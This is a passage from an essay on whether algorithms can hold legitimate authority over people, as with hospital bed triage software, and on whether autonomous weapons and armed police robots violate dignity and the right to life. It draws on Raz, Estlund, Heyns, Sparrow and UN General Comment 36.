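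Raz's "normal justification" condition requires that Maria would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following the software than by not following it. Maria wants the bed, but she also has reasons of fairness towards the other patient, and from a stretcher she is in a poor position to judge which of them needs it more. If those reasons carry enough weight, she conforms better to her reasons overall by accepting the decision. The condition also has to hold for her in particular. If the software is excellent on average but misjudges people with her rare lung disease, it may have authority over the other patient but none over Maria. Raz accepted that authority can vary from person to person in this way, and suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the state's authority on the safety of drugs.

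His "independence" condition requires that getting the right answer matter more than deciding for oneself. Allocating a scarce bed probably meets this condition, but deciding whether Maria should go on a ventilator at all probably doesn't, even if the software could predict better than she could which choice she would regret.

The "dependence" condition requires an authority to base its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the people under it. Suppose the hospital had trained the software to free up beds as cheaply as possible, and by luck this produced the same ranking. The patients would get the right result, but the decision would not be an attempt to serve them. It is debatable whether software attempts anything. A defender could attribute the attempt to the people who choose the software's goal and test whether the software meets it, but then the authority may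 belong to those people.

In 2006 Raz added that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Maria need not have checked the software, but a reasonable inquiry would have to show that it met the other conditions. Published results are therefore very important, because if a company keeps its mileage secret, nobody outside can establish how safe its cars are, even if they are the safest in the world. Kirby argues that Raz needs the condition to support his claim that people who follow an authority are still using their own judgement, but that it conflicts with his view that governments may promote a good life among citizens who have false beliefs about what is good.

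Raz thinks that when an authority meets these conditions, its commands replace some of a person's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. There is a practical argument for this. Suppose a doctor makes 10 errors per 100 decisions and a piece of software makes 4. If she overrides the software whenever she disagrees with it, she will still make 10 errors. She can improve on the software only if she can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

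Raz's theory therefore gives a very accurate machine a serious claim to authority over Maria and her doctors, but it gives an autonomous drone no such claim over the soldiers it attacks. The drone doesn't tell them to do anything, and being killed doesn't help them act on their own reasons. At most, its accuracy gives the commander a reason to rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the power to impose duties from a mere liberty to issue and enforce commands, which people may have no duty to obey. Since no one thinks an enemy soldier has a duty to stand still when attacked, defenders of autonomous weapons need something closer to a liberty.

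### Experts and bosses

David Estlund denies that expertise alone gives anyone authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues against rule by the wise, even assuming that some people do know best. An expert may be right, he says, but that doesn't make the expert anyone's boss. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept.

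To test this objection, imagine Maria's case in two hospitals with identical software. The first belongs to a health cooperative. Its members, including Maria, saw the software's error rates, debated its rules and voted to adopt it. They can also vote to remove it. In the second, managers installed the software without telling anyone, and Maria arrived by ambulance. In both, the software gives the bed to the other patient, who would benefit more from it.

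At the cooperative, Maria can say who gave the software its role, and she was one of them. At the second hospital, the managers can point only to the number of lives saved, which is the kind of answer Estlund rejects. Doctors hold their position because of licences, professional duties and laws, as well as their skill. If the managers reply that patients never voted for the doctors either, they would still have to show that some similar arrangement covers the software.

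The software's expertise is also narrower than it looks. It may be very good at predicting who will survive, but that doesn't make it an expert on whether a hospital should try to save the most lives, save the most years of life or treat the sickest first. Reasonable people disagree about this, and someone has to choose a goal before anyone can calculate an error rate for the software's decisions.

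Estlund also gives defenders of delegation a reply. He imagines a flight attendant who directs passengers to help the injured after a plane crash. He argues that a passenger who refuses to accept her authority is still bound by it, because refusing would be wrong. It might similarly be wrong for Maria to reject a system that saves more patients. However, the passengers need the flight attendant because no one else is organising the rescue. If a competent doctor is available on the ward, Maria can reject the software and still cooperate in a fair allocation, though perhaps a slightly less accurate one. The reply works best where, without the machine, there would be chaos or the decision would come too late.

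Other critics of Raz make similar points. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the normal justification condition doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Stephen Darwall holds that a person may be wise to follow someone's instructions yet not be answerable to them for disobeying. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism, so the matter isn't settled. But a patient who ignores good software seems imprudent or selfish, and it would be strange to say she wronged the software.

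### Understanding the decision

John Danaher applies Estlund's argument to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He accepts that algorithms may improve the results of public decisions, but worries that they leave people little opportunity to take part in those decisions or understand them, which he considers necessary for legitimacy. He examines whether people could resist such systems or find ways to live with them, and is pessimistic about both.

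The second hospital fails Danaher's test because its patients neither took part nor understood. The cooperative does better, but a single vote isn't enough. If the supplier retrains the software a year later, the members are living under a system they have never assessed. Defenders of delegation can answer that few patients follow a doctor's reasoning either, and that a person can understand a system's goal and track record without understanding its calculations. That seems right, provided that the members receive new results after each change and can still vote the software out. Patients have rarely had more participation than this, though it is less than Danaher wants.

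In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that members of a political community must be able to determine whether those with power are using it legitimately and have the authority to use it. Those with power must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them. They owe this duty to the community as a whole, so giving Maria a printout of her score would not fulfil it.

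On this view, the cooperative's vote is not enough if the hospital later keeps the software's workings secret, because members could not tell whether the software was still following the rules they had adopted. The second hospital could partly repair its position by publishing everything. But an explanation would not give its managers the right to install the software. It would only let people check whether the managers had that right, and it may show that they did not.

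Some defenders would say that demanding explanations leads to more deaths if the most accurate system is also the hardest to explain. This conflict is real but perhaps smaller than it seems, because Lazar's argument concerns whether people can judge the use of power. A hospital's goals, test results and records of appeals can often help them do so, even when no one can trace every step of the calculation.

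### Deciders who could be in one's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. Unlike a juror, a machine could not end up as a defendant. Greater accuracy and better explanations would not answer this objection, which would apply even if the machine reached exactly the same verdicts as a jury.

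The doctor who denies Maria a bed may need one herself next winter, but the software never will. This is true at both hospitals. At the cooperative, however, everyone who voted for the rule could become a patient under it, as Maria did. The managers of the second hospital don't face that risk if they use a private clinic.

Whether reversibility among the rule-makers is enough probably depends on how much the decision leaves to judgement. If the software only applies a rule about survival chances, people who may someday need a hospital bed have already made the important choices. Much more of the judgement is left to the software if it has to decide whether someone deserves mercy. Human institutions don't always satisfy the principle either, since a wealthy judge may sentence people for crimes that no wealthy person would be tempted to commit. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that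 the judge would still face the same courts if she were accused.

### What consent can do

The cooperative did better on most of these tests because its patients had accepted the system. Philosophers disagree about how far such acceptance can give a system authority. A. John Simmons and Leslie Green hold that people have a right not to have others impose duties on them, and that only consent can waive it. Raz gives consent a small role: it may legitimate an authority that nearly meets his conditions, but not one that falls well short. If the cooperative's software made worse decisions than its doctors, Raz would deny that the vote gave it authority, while a consent theorist could say that the members had bound themselves to a mediocre system.

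Silence rarely counts as consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons thinks that behaviour counts as tacit consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to give it, consenting is not difficult, and the consequences of refusing aren't prohibitive. Maria, arriving by ambulance at a hospital that has told her nothing, meets at most the third condition. David Hume compared people who remain in the country of their birth to a man whom others have carried aboard a ship, and who can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. His staying on board doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. Maria's staying at the only hospital in town is similarly weak evidence of consent.

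But a bad alternative doesn't always invalidate consent. People buy health insurance because they fear being without care, and the contract still binds them. So the cooperative's members, who did at least commit themselves to the software, may have done so validly even if they joined because they were afraid of having no hospital.

Passengers accept a driverless car by getting into it, but the pedestrians around it haven't agreed to the risk, just as they never agreed to share the street with drunk or distracted drivers. Legislators decide which risks to pedestrians are acceptable, and pedestrians consent only by voting. Locke thought such consent had a limit, because no one could give an authority the power to destroy its subjects. A rule for sharing scarce hospital beds doesn't obviously cross that limit, since any such rule has to leave someone without a bed, but a police robot with permission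 to kill comes much closer to crossing it.

Defenders of delegation can also drop the claim that the machine has authority. In December 1969, US officials drew birth dates from a glass container to determine which young men the government would draft first. The draw had no expertise, no reasons for its results and no stake in the war. Any authority it had came from the government that chose the method, and people who rejected the draft blamed the government. A hospital could likewise claim the authority to decide and treat its software as a method of exercising it. Accuracy would then matter for a different reason, because a hospital that knowingly passes over a better method owes its patients an explanation.

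This reply places every requirement for legitimacy on the institution, which must have the right to make the decision, be able to take it back from the machine and answer for the result. A hospital can have this relationship with its patients, and a state with its citizens, but an army does not have it with the enemy soldiers its drone attacks. Those soldiers have not consented to the army's authority, yet the law of war allows the army to kill them with either a rifle or a drone. Their lack of consent therefore cannot make the drone worse than the rifle. If the drone is worse, the reason must be how using it treats them, as people who argue from human dignity believe.

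## Does killing by a machine's decision violate human dignity?

Anton, a hypothetical enemy soldier, is walking to the latrine when an autonomous drone kills him. The law of war lets his opponents attack him almost anywhere, armed or not. The attack broke no targeting rule, so any objection on his behalf must be about how he was killed. Some people would say the drone violated his dignity because it could not understand the value of his life. Others would say it treated him as an object, or removed the chance that a person would see him and decide not to shoot. Each of these arguments can fail without the others failing.

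Human rights treaties give dignity a prominent place without defining it. In a 2018 post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, distinguished two main accounts. On one, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, dignity is the unconditional worth people have because they can govern themselves by moral principles. On the other, developed by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, it is a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone. Pop doubts that either account explains what is special about autonomous weapons. Any weapon that kills a person destroys that person's ability to govern themselves. And if being killed by something lower offends a person's rank, then bacteria that kill people violate human dignity too, which is hard to believe. She advises people to stop using the word in this debate until they agree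 on what it means.

Her criticism provides a useful test for any argument from dignity, which must rest on an objection to the drone that doesn't apply equally to a rifle.

### Grasping the value of a life

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) starts from the premise that every person has inherent worth. It argues that killing someone without taking that worth into account violates their dignity, and that machines cannot take it into account because they do not understand the value of a life. By this argument, even a machine that never hit a wrong target would violate the dignity of the people it killed.

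Human Rights Watch supports the claim about understanding by citing the philosopher Peter Asaro, who says that people know what a life is worth because they have suffered losses and will die themselves. The organisation adds that a robot bears no psychological burden after killing and lacks the compassion that makes most people reluctant to kill.

One objection is that bombs and mines do not recognise their victims either. Supporters of the dignity argument usually reply that a person who understood the value of life aimed the bomb. This reply works for a sniper or a drone pilot, but less well for a gunner who shells a map reference, and hardly at all for a soldier who lays a mine and never learns who stepped on it. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so supporters can accept the comparison with mines, but few supporters want to ban artillery.

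A human may also have made the decision earlier. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) holds that autonomous weapons decide nothing and only execute targeting rules that people programmed. If so, someone who could grasp the value of Anton's life did decide that soldiers like him should die, perhaps in an office a year before. Shany and Shereshevsky, who oppose these weapons, concede in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that it is unclear how a soldier's decision on the battlefield differs morally from that of the people who programmed and deployed the machine.

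Renic and Schwarz answer in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that such systems also learn from data. The engineers may therefore never have considered the rule that led to Anton's death. Heyns argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that whoever develops or activates the weapon cannot fully know the situation in which it will fire.

Both answers have force, but they change the objection. The objection is now that the people who understood what Anton's life was worth decided too early and knew too little. How early they decided and how little they knew are matters of degree. For example, a commander who watches a trench on live video and sends a drone that will arrive in two minutes knows more about the men in it than most artillery officers know about the people they shell.

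Human soldiers don't always consider the worth of the people they kill either. Heyns replied that some humans don't understand the importance of life, but machines by their nature never can. Renic and Schwarz accept that humans fall short all the time, so their objection is also to the missing capacity. But it is hard to see what Anton gains from a capacity that his killer doesn't use. A soldier who understands what a life is worth and kills him for fun arguably shows him more contempt than a machine that understands nothing.

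A shark cannot grasp the value of a life any more than a machine can, yet nobody thinks a shark violates the dignity of a swimmer it kills. The natural explanation is that no person sent the shark, so a machine's lack of understanding matters less than the attitude of the people who sent it.

### People as objects

Robert Sparrow's argument in *Robots and Respect* is about that attitude. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war people must treat each other as persons. Nagel held that a hostile act should be directed at someone as a "subject", and that he should be able to recognise himself as its target. Killing can be compatible with this, because a soldier who checks whether someone is a fighter or a civilian already acknowledges that the person may have a right not to be attacked.

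If the drone is Anton's killer, this relationship is missing, since nobody decided whether he in particular should live or die. Sparrow finds this idea powerful but doesn't rely on it, because a drone that is not a moral agent may be only a tool. The relationship would then be between Anton and the officer who launched the drone. She didn't know who he was, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates rarely knows whom it will kill either. When a soldier lays a mine, the victim has not even been determined. Sparrow concludes that neither the officer's ignorance nor the fact that the victim was undetermined at launch rules out respect, though he notes that the comparison may make people more uneasy about missiles and mines rather than less uneasy about robots.

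Sparrow's own argument depends on social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. Convention partly determines what counts as mutilation or mistreatment. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a similar contempt, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. This view gives him an answer to the objection that a missile does the same damage whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter. If the robot is the officer's tool, it is her means of killing, and she can be at fault for choosing a degrading means even if the explosive is ordinary.

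The weakness of this argument is that conventions change. If people became used to killer robots, using them would presumably stop being disrespectful, and the revulsion that Sparrow relies on may partly reflect films or a belief that robots are inaccurate. He replies that the duty to respect even dead enemies is much more stable than the customs that define what counts as respect, and that chemical weapons also seemed legitimate to many people before a long debate led to their prohibition. He admits that the case is much weaker than critics might prefer, but considers it strong enough to justify a treaty. His survey is more than a decade old, and an argument that depends on what people think needs more recent evidence.

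Renic and Schwarz argue that the disrespect lies in the targeting process. An image-recognition system receives a picture of Anton as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. It has learned which patterns go with the label "enemy soldier". It estimates, as a percentage, how well the new picture fits those patterns, and attacks if the figure passes a threshold. Whether Anton is attacked depends on how he compares with a set of other people, so nothing unique to him affects the result. Heyns made the same complaint when he wrote that one person's death becomes indistinguishable from that of everyone else in range.

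This account answers the objection that all weapons tear bodies apart. Renic and Schwarz accept that an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may cause identical injuries, and object only to how the autonomous drone picks its victims. But soldiers also classify people, and Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that sorting enemies into categories is as old as war. A sniper who shoots at a uniform knows nothing about the man inside it, and the law of war doesn't require him to find out. Their objection is more convincing in counterterrorism and city fighting, where enemies don't wear uniforms and a system must infer from data who they are. A classification error there can kill a civilian, so in those settings the objection overlaps with ordinary worries about accuracy.

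Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, gives the example of a university that buys a derelict building full of disease-carrying vermin. Most people would be happy to send in an autonomous robot to exterminate them. The same people may balk at sending one to kill human beings, even if it picks its targets as accurately as a person would, because this seems to treat the victims as no better than rats.

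Kahn takes the worry seriously but rejects a complete ban. On his view, an attack in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes fighters from civilians, does not target civilians, and minimizes incidental harm to them. A weapon that behaved exactly like a responsible soldier could meet this standard. Human Rights Watch would object that his standard covers only what the weapon does, when the dispute is whether that is enough.

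### The freedom not to shoot

George Orwell fought in the Spanish Civil War and later described seeing a man jump out of an enemy trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he did not fire, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

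The philosopher Michael Walzer retold this story in *Just and Unjust Wars* alongside others about soldiers who spared an enemy they could lawfully have killed, including one who was taking a bath. These have become known as the "naked soldier" cases. Walzer thought the refusals were central to the rules of war, because recognising someone's right to life means recognising a person as valuable as oneself. He did not say that shooting would have been a crime.

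Alex Leveringhaus objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that a killer robot lacks the ability to do otherwise, and so cannot put down its gun out of pity for the person it has orders to kill. Heyns argued that such weapons remove a barrier to killing, because at present an attack must be legal and a human being must also think it warranted in the particular case. Soldiers sometimes find that an attack is "lawful, but it's awful" and hold back. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could easily have shot down a crippled American B-17 bomber. Doing so would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted the plane to safety.

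Heyns also worried that someone facing a machine has no hope of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He conceded that most targets in modern war have no real chance of doing so anyway, but he thought that this hope had never been completely excluded before, and that a world without it would be bleaker for everyone.

Shany and Shereshevsky shift the emphasis from compassion to the soldier's ability to choose to spare his enemy, whether out of pity, principle or whim. They connect this with Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of his own life. A soldier who can refuse to fire remains more than a cog in the war, and his enemy can believe that his own fate is not yet sealed. They therefore treat decision-support systems, which leave the final choice to a person, as a different moral problem.

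They add an argument from the structure of the law of war, which permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. On this reading, the law's drafters accepted killing as a regrettable compromise and left soldiers room to kill less than the law allows. An autonomous weapon ordered to attack every lawful target could obey each rule and still defeat the purpose of leaving soldiers that choice. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that armies would then always use all the force the law permits.

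This seems to be the best of the dignity arguments, because it rests on something Anton really loses. It also explains why a rifle is different, since the person holding it might not fire. But the difference is smaller for long-range weapons, because a rocket crew 30 kilometres away could not have seen the trousers that Orwell saw.

Military discipline further limits the choice. Even if international law does not require a soldier to shoot, his sergeant can order him to, and the army may punish him for refusing. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge these pressures and place the choice with the soldier and others in the chain of command. One could object that a commander who launches an autonomous drone is also in the chain of command and could have decided not to launch it. Shany and Shereshevsky would have to reply that she chooses too early, before anyone can see the man with his trousers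 in his hands.

An open outcome also probably has no value in itself. An engineer could make a drone spare one lawful target in ten at random. Anton's fate would then be uncertain until the last moment, giving him some reason to hope, but a lottery would hardly restore his dignity. If a soldier's whim is better than a random number, it must be because somebody looked at Anton and let him live.

Shany and Shereshevsky admit two limits to their argument, one of which is that other considerations can override it, particularly if autonomous weapons far outperform people and considerably reduce harm and suffering. Their argument raises the bar for using such weapons but does not rule them out in every case. In a hypothetical campaign, an army can attack 1,000 enemy soldiers. Human troops would spare 50 of them and kill the other 950, along with 100 civilians. Machines would kill all 1,000 soldiers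 and 60 civilians.

| | Enemy soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human troops | 950 | 100 | 1,050 |
| Machines | 1,000 | 60 | 1,060 |

The machines save 40 civilians, but 10 more people die overall. Whether that is a gain depends on how much the lives of lawful targets count, and critics who argue from dignity insist that those lives do count.

The other limit is that the argument from the permissive structure of the law would be much weaker if a weapon could follow the law and imitate human mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky are less sure that this would weaken the argument from choice, because the weapon's mercy would also be programmed. They see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, and warn that a machine that copied human behaviour might also copy revenge and hatred.

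Simple restraint would not require much imitation, though. An army could forbid its drones to attack anyone who is alone and unarmed, which would have saved Anton. Armies already give their soldiers rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, so unlimited force is the commanders' choice, not an inevitable result of automation. But no one can list in advance everything that might make a soldier hesitate, and nobody would have thought to include the trousers.

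### Hot and cold cruelty

A soldier who can choose to hold his fire, as Orwell did, can also choose to murder prisoners. Heller argues that anyone who cites soldiers' compassion as a reason to oppose autonomous weapons must also count the times soldiers show none and deliberately kill civilians. He thinks critics compare the machine with an idealised soldier instead of a real one.

Shany and Shereshevsky hoped to avoid this objection by defending choice instead of emotion, but a soldier who is free to choose mercy can also choose cruelty. They could reply that the law always allows soldiers to spare a lawful target and never allows them to kill a prisoner, so one can value the freedom to spare and still try to suppress the freedom to kill prisoners. That is true, but any soldier an army recruits will be able to make either choice.

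Renic and Schwarz agree that rage and hatred cause atrocities, but argue that some of the worst were organised killing carried out without strong feeling, and that autonomous weapons are more likely to encourage such killing than to prevent it. Their examples include the Boer War, in which British forces measured the success of operations by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and the Nazi camps, where guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles. They stress that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide. A closer comparison is the Vietnam War, in which the American command measured progress by the number of enemy dead and troops came to see almost anyone in peasant clothes as a potential enemy.

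Renic and Schwarz explain the pattern with the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. An authority approves the killing, the work breaks down into routine steps that leave few occasions for moral doubt, and the killers stop seeing their victims as human. Renic and Schwarz expect machines to strengthen all three tendencies. Operators defer to a computer whose calculations they can't follow, each engineer or officer handles a small part of the task, and the targets appear as data. They also worry that the people who do the killing lose some of their moral agency. Heyns shared this worry and extended it to the citizens in whose name an army sends its robots.

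The history is good evidence that people can kill on a large scale without hatred. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because these killings happened without them. We can only predict whether the weapons would make matters worse, and the answer probably depends on the government. A state that wants to limit killing might use them to restrain its troops, but a state with a killing quota would find them more obedient than soldiers.

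Heller accuses Renic and Schwarz of comparing an imaginary humane soldier with reality, and they accuse him of doing the same with an imaginary weapon that works as intended in the confusion of war. They continued the exchange in a symposium, Schwarz and Renic (2025) in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* and Heller in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

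### Lives weighed in advance

Even a humane and accurate weapon needs instructions about whom it may kill, and people must write them before they know the circumstances. Heyns thought this was wrong in itself. He compared it to a mandatory death penalty, under which legislators decide in advance that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die and the judge can't consider the individual case. Human rights bodies widely regard such laws as violating the right to life.

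His other comparison was with a German case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers were going to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006, holding that the state would be treating the innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save other people. The court held this regardless of how many people were on the ground, and even if the passengers would probably die soon anyway. It did not object on these grounds to shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers, since they were responsible for the danger.

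Heyns thought part of the wrong was that legislators had decided a hypothetical case in advance. But the Act left the final decision to a minister, so a human being would have considered the actual plane. The court's main concern was who would die, and for what purpose. Anton is more like the hijackers than the passengers, at least in that the law allows others to attack him for what he is part of. The passengers are more like the civilians whom an army expects to kill alongside its target. The law of war accepts those deaths if they are not excessive, whether a pilot or a machine releases the bomb. Applied to war, the court's reasoning would condemn a lot of ordinary bombing, but its judgment concerned peacetime. The judgment would be a serious obstacle to a German police robot with instructions to kill one bystander to save five.

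Driverless cars raise the same issue, even though no one intends to kill. In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving. The rules prohibit any choice between victims of an unavoidable accident based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also prohibit offsetting one victim against another, and people who help create the risk must not sacrifice those who don't. Under the rules, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable.

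These rules can look inconsistent, since reducing injuries overall may mean that a particular person suffers one she would otherwise have escaped. They are consistent if it matters when the decision is made. When engineers write the program, nobody knows who will be in an accident, and a rule that prevents injuries lowers the risk for each person on the road. Each person therefore has reason to accept the rule beforehand, even if it later harms her. The airline passengers had no such reason, because when the minister gave the order, everyone would have known who was going to die.

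So deciding about lives by a rule made in advance does not always violate dignity, and may be acceptable when the rule makes everyone it covers safer. Civilians in a town that an army is going to attack anyway could have reason to prefer an autonomous weapon that kills fewer bystanders, though Sparrow objects that a preference between two threats is closer to coercion than to consent. Anton has no comparable reason to accept a weapon that is better at finding him. Cars and weapons also differ in what they look for. According to Human Rights Watch, weapons that target people would rely on profiles based on proxies such as weight, heat or sound, while the German rules forbid a car to choose its victims by physical characteristics.

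### When dignity favours the machine

Kahn argues that protecting civilians' dignity can require autonomous weapons. In his example, an officer fighting a just war has to capture an important position. The only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians, but she also has machines that can reliably tell civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks dignity permits her to send the machines, and requires it if taking the position would also prevent large-scale abuse of civilians. He reaches the same conclusion even if her soldiers are well disciplined, as long as the machines are better at sparing civilians and nothing else counts against using them.

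Heyns anticipated this kind of argument. He accepted that a ban on fully autonomous weapons might lead to more deaths, but argued that human rights law doesn't always require the safest option. It forbids torture even when it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even when it might uncover a terrorist plot. In his view, the right to life protects a dignified life rather than mere biological survival.

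The comparison with torture assumes that the drone wrongs Anton in a comparable way, which is the point in dispute. Nearly everyone agrees that torture wrongs the victim, which is why a good result does not easily excuse it. The drone's opponents would need to show that the drone does too before asking civilians to die to prevent that wrong. Heyns's argument is more persuasive if the gain in safety is small or uncertain.

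The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher warned in 2016 against applying the idea of dignity too broadly. He argued that a weapon may violate people's dignity by terrorising or humiliating them, but that piloted aircraft can do this just as much. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) reviewed several meanings of dignity and concluded that autonomous weapons offend against it in various ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She therefore advised opponents to raise several kinds of objection rather than rely on dignity alone.

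Birnbacher and Sharkey seem right that the offence is not unique to autonomous weapons, but it can still be wrong. Most states banned anti-personnel mines without first showing that nothing else was as bad. Human Rights Watch already follows something like Sharkey's advice, since dignity is only one of six human rights grounds on which it opposes autonomous weapons. Diplomats who find dignity too vague to write into a treaty can still consider the other five, beginning with the right to life.

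## What does the right to life require when a machine uses force?

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined, provides that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." States may therefore kill in some circumstances. Whether they may use a machine to do it depends largely on the meaning of "arbitrarily", which the treaty doesn't define.

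The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) gives the most detailed official reading of "arbitrary". The Committee's 18 independent experts monitor how states apply the Covenant. In their view, a killing that breaks international or domestic law is normally arbitrary. A killing that domestic law allows can also be arbitrary if, for example, it is unjust or inappropriate, lacks predictability or due process, or is not reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The Committee considers any killing based on discrimination arbitrary. If a police robot mistook phones for guns more often when black people were holding them, a resulting death could violate Article 6 even if the robot rarely made mistakes overall.

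In paragraph 65, the Committee turned to autonomous weapons, which it described as lacking "human compassion and judgement". It warned that developing them poses hard problems of law and ethics for the right to life, among them who would be legally responsible for their use. It concluded that such systems "should not be developed and put into operation", in war or in peace, "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and with other relevant rules of international law.

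The condition in the last clause makes the paragraph a presumption against these weapons rather than a ban, and a state that wants them has to show that their use would be lawful. Yuval Shany and Heyns were both members of the Committee at the time. Shany and Shereshevsky say that the paragraph identifies difficult questions without answering them definitively. On their reading, it recommends that states assess a weapon's effect on human rights in advance, much as a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons, but it leaves the outcome open.

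A general comment doesn't bind states the way a treaty does. Still, Human Rights Watch describes the Committee's interpretations as authoritative, and the International Court of Justice held in 2010, in a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, that it should give them "great weight" although it had no duty to follow them. A government would not break the law merely by ignoring paragraph 65, but it would if its weapon killed someone arbitrarily. The practical issue is what a machine would have to do to avoid killing arbitrarily.

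### A robot and a man with a metal object

In peacetime, a killing by the state is arbitrary unless the state shows that it met every requirement of the right to life. Heyns set out this test in a 2014 report on killings by police.

Suppose an armed police robot patrolling a shopping centre at night meets a man holding a metal object, which might be a pistol, a wrench or a phone. The robot can lawfully fire only if a published law that meets international standards authorises it to use lethal force. The force must also have a legitimate aim, and only protecting someone from death or serious injury counts. If the man is a thief who threatens nobody, the robot must let him escape rather than shoot him.

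Firing must also be necessary, and Heyns divides this test into three parts. There must be no way to avoid potentially lethal force, the robot must use no more force than it needs, and the man must pose an immediate threat, which Heyns describes as "a matter of seconds, not hours". A police officer who thinks that the man is raising a pistol at her may fire in self-defence. The robot has no life to defend, so if the man is alone with it, nobody is in danger even if he has a pistol, and the robot may not shoot him even to save itself from destruction. If the necessity test is followed, an armed robot may therefore kill in fewer situations than an officer may.

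If a shopper is standing nearby, the robot has to work out whether the man is about to hurt her. Recognising a gun isn't enough, because he may be a security guard, and even software with a low error rate can often be wrong about who is armed. In an invented example, police robots meet 10,000 people with metal objects, of whom 100 have guns. The software recognises 95 of the guns but also mistakes 2% of the 9,900 harmless objects for guns, which makes 198 false alarms. About two-thirds of the people it identifies as armed are therefore unarmed. Human officers also meet far more unarmed people than armed ones, but they can take account of what the man is saying and whether he looks angry or lost.

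Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine will ever read such signs as well as a person does. It adds that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed robot, which could then mistake their fear for aggression. Predictions about what computers will never do have often been wrong, but under paragraph 65 a police force would still need evidence that its robot could judge threats in real encounters. It is hard to see how the force could collect that evidence safely.

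Proportionality limits force even when less force won't work. Heyns compares necessity to a ladder of increasing force and proportionality to a scale that determines how far up the ladder the police may go. If the man is about to smash a jeweller's window with the wrench, shooting him may be the only way to stop him, but it would still be unlawful because protecting a window doesn't justify killing someone. Under the UN's 1990 principles on police firearms, officers may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. A programmer could quite easily write a rule against killing to protect property.

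Lethal force must also be a last resort. Police have to try persuasion, warnings and less dangerous weapons first if these have any chance of working. A robot might do well here, since it can keep talking while someone points a gun at it, or move between the man and the shopper. It would do badly if the police armed it only with a gun, and the Committee expects states to supply their forces with less lethal equipment.

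The police must also plan operations so that they are less likely to have to shoot anyone. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, in the mistaken belief that they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1995 that the soldiers' honest mistake did not violate the right to life, but that the poor control and organisation of the operation did. A robot can't make an honest mistake, because it has no beliefs. If it shot a man who was holding a phone, a court would have to examine the actions of the people who tested it, set its threshold for firing and sent it out with a gun.

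### Robots under police control

In the best-known police killing with a robot, officers chose the target, the weapon and the moment, so the robot was not an autonomous weapon. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers in Dallas, Texas, then took refuge in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him by remote control and detonated the charge, killing him.

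Human control did not by itself make the killing lawful. The police chief said that any other option would have put officers in grave danger, and Johnson was armed and had already killed. But he was cornered, and a robot that lets officers keep their distance may also let them wait. Under Heyns's test, the lawfulness of the killing depends on whether Johnson posed an immediate threat to someone when the bomb went off.

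Six years later, on 29 November 2022, San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8–3 for a general policy that would let police use robots to kill when there was an imminent risk to life that outweighed any other available option. The police said they had no plans to arm robots with guns but might fit them with explosives in extreme cases. A week later, after protests, the board prohibited lethal use for the time being and sent the matter back to a committee.

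These robots would also have been remotely controlled. The policy's wording was fairly close to the international standard because it required an imminent threat to life, but many residents still objected to police using robots to kill. Some feared that officers would find it easier to kill from a distance, an objection that applies to all remote weapons.

### The same man in a war

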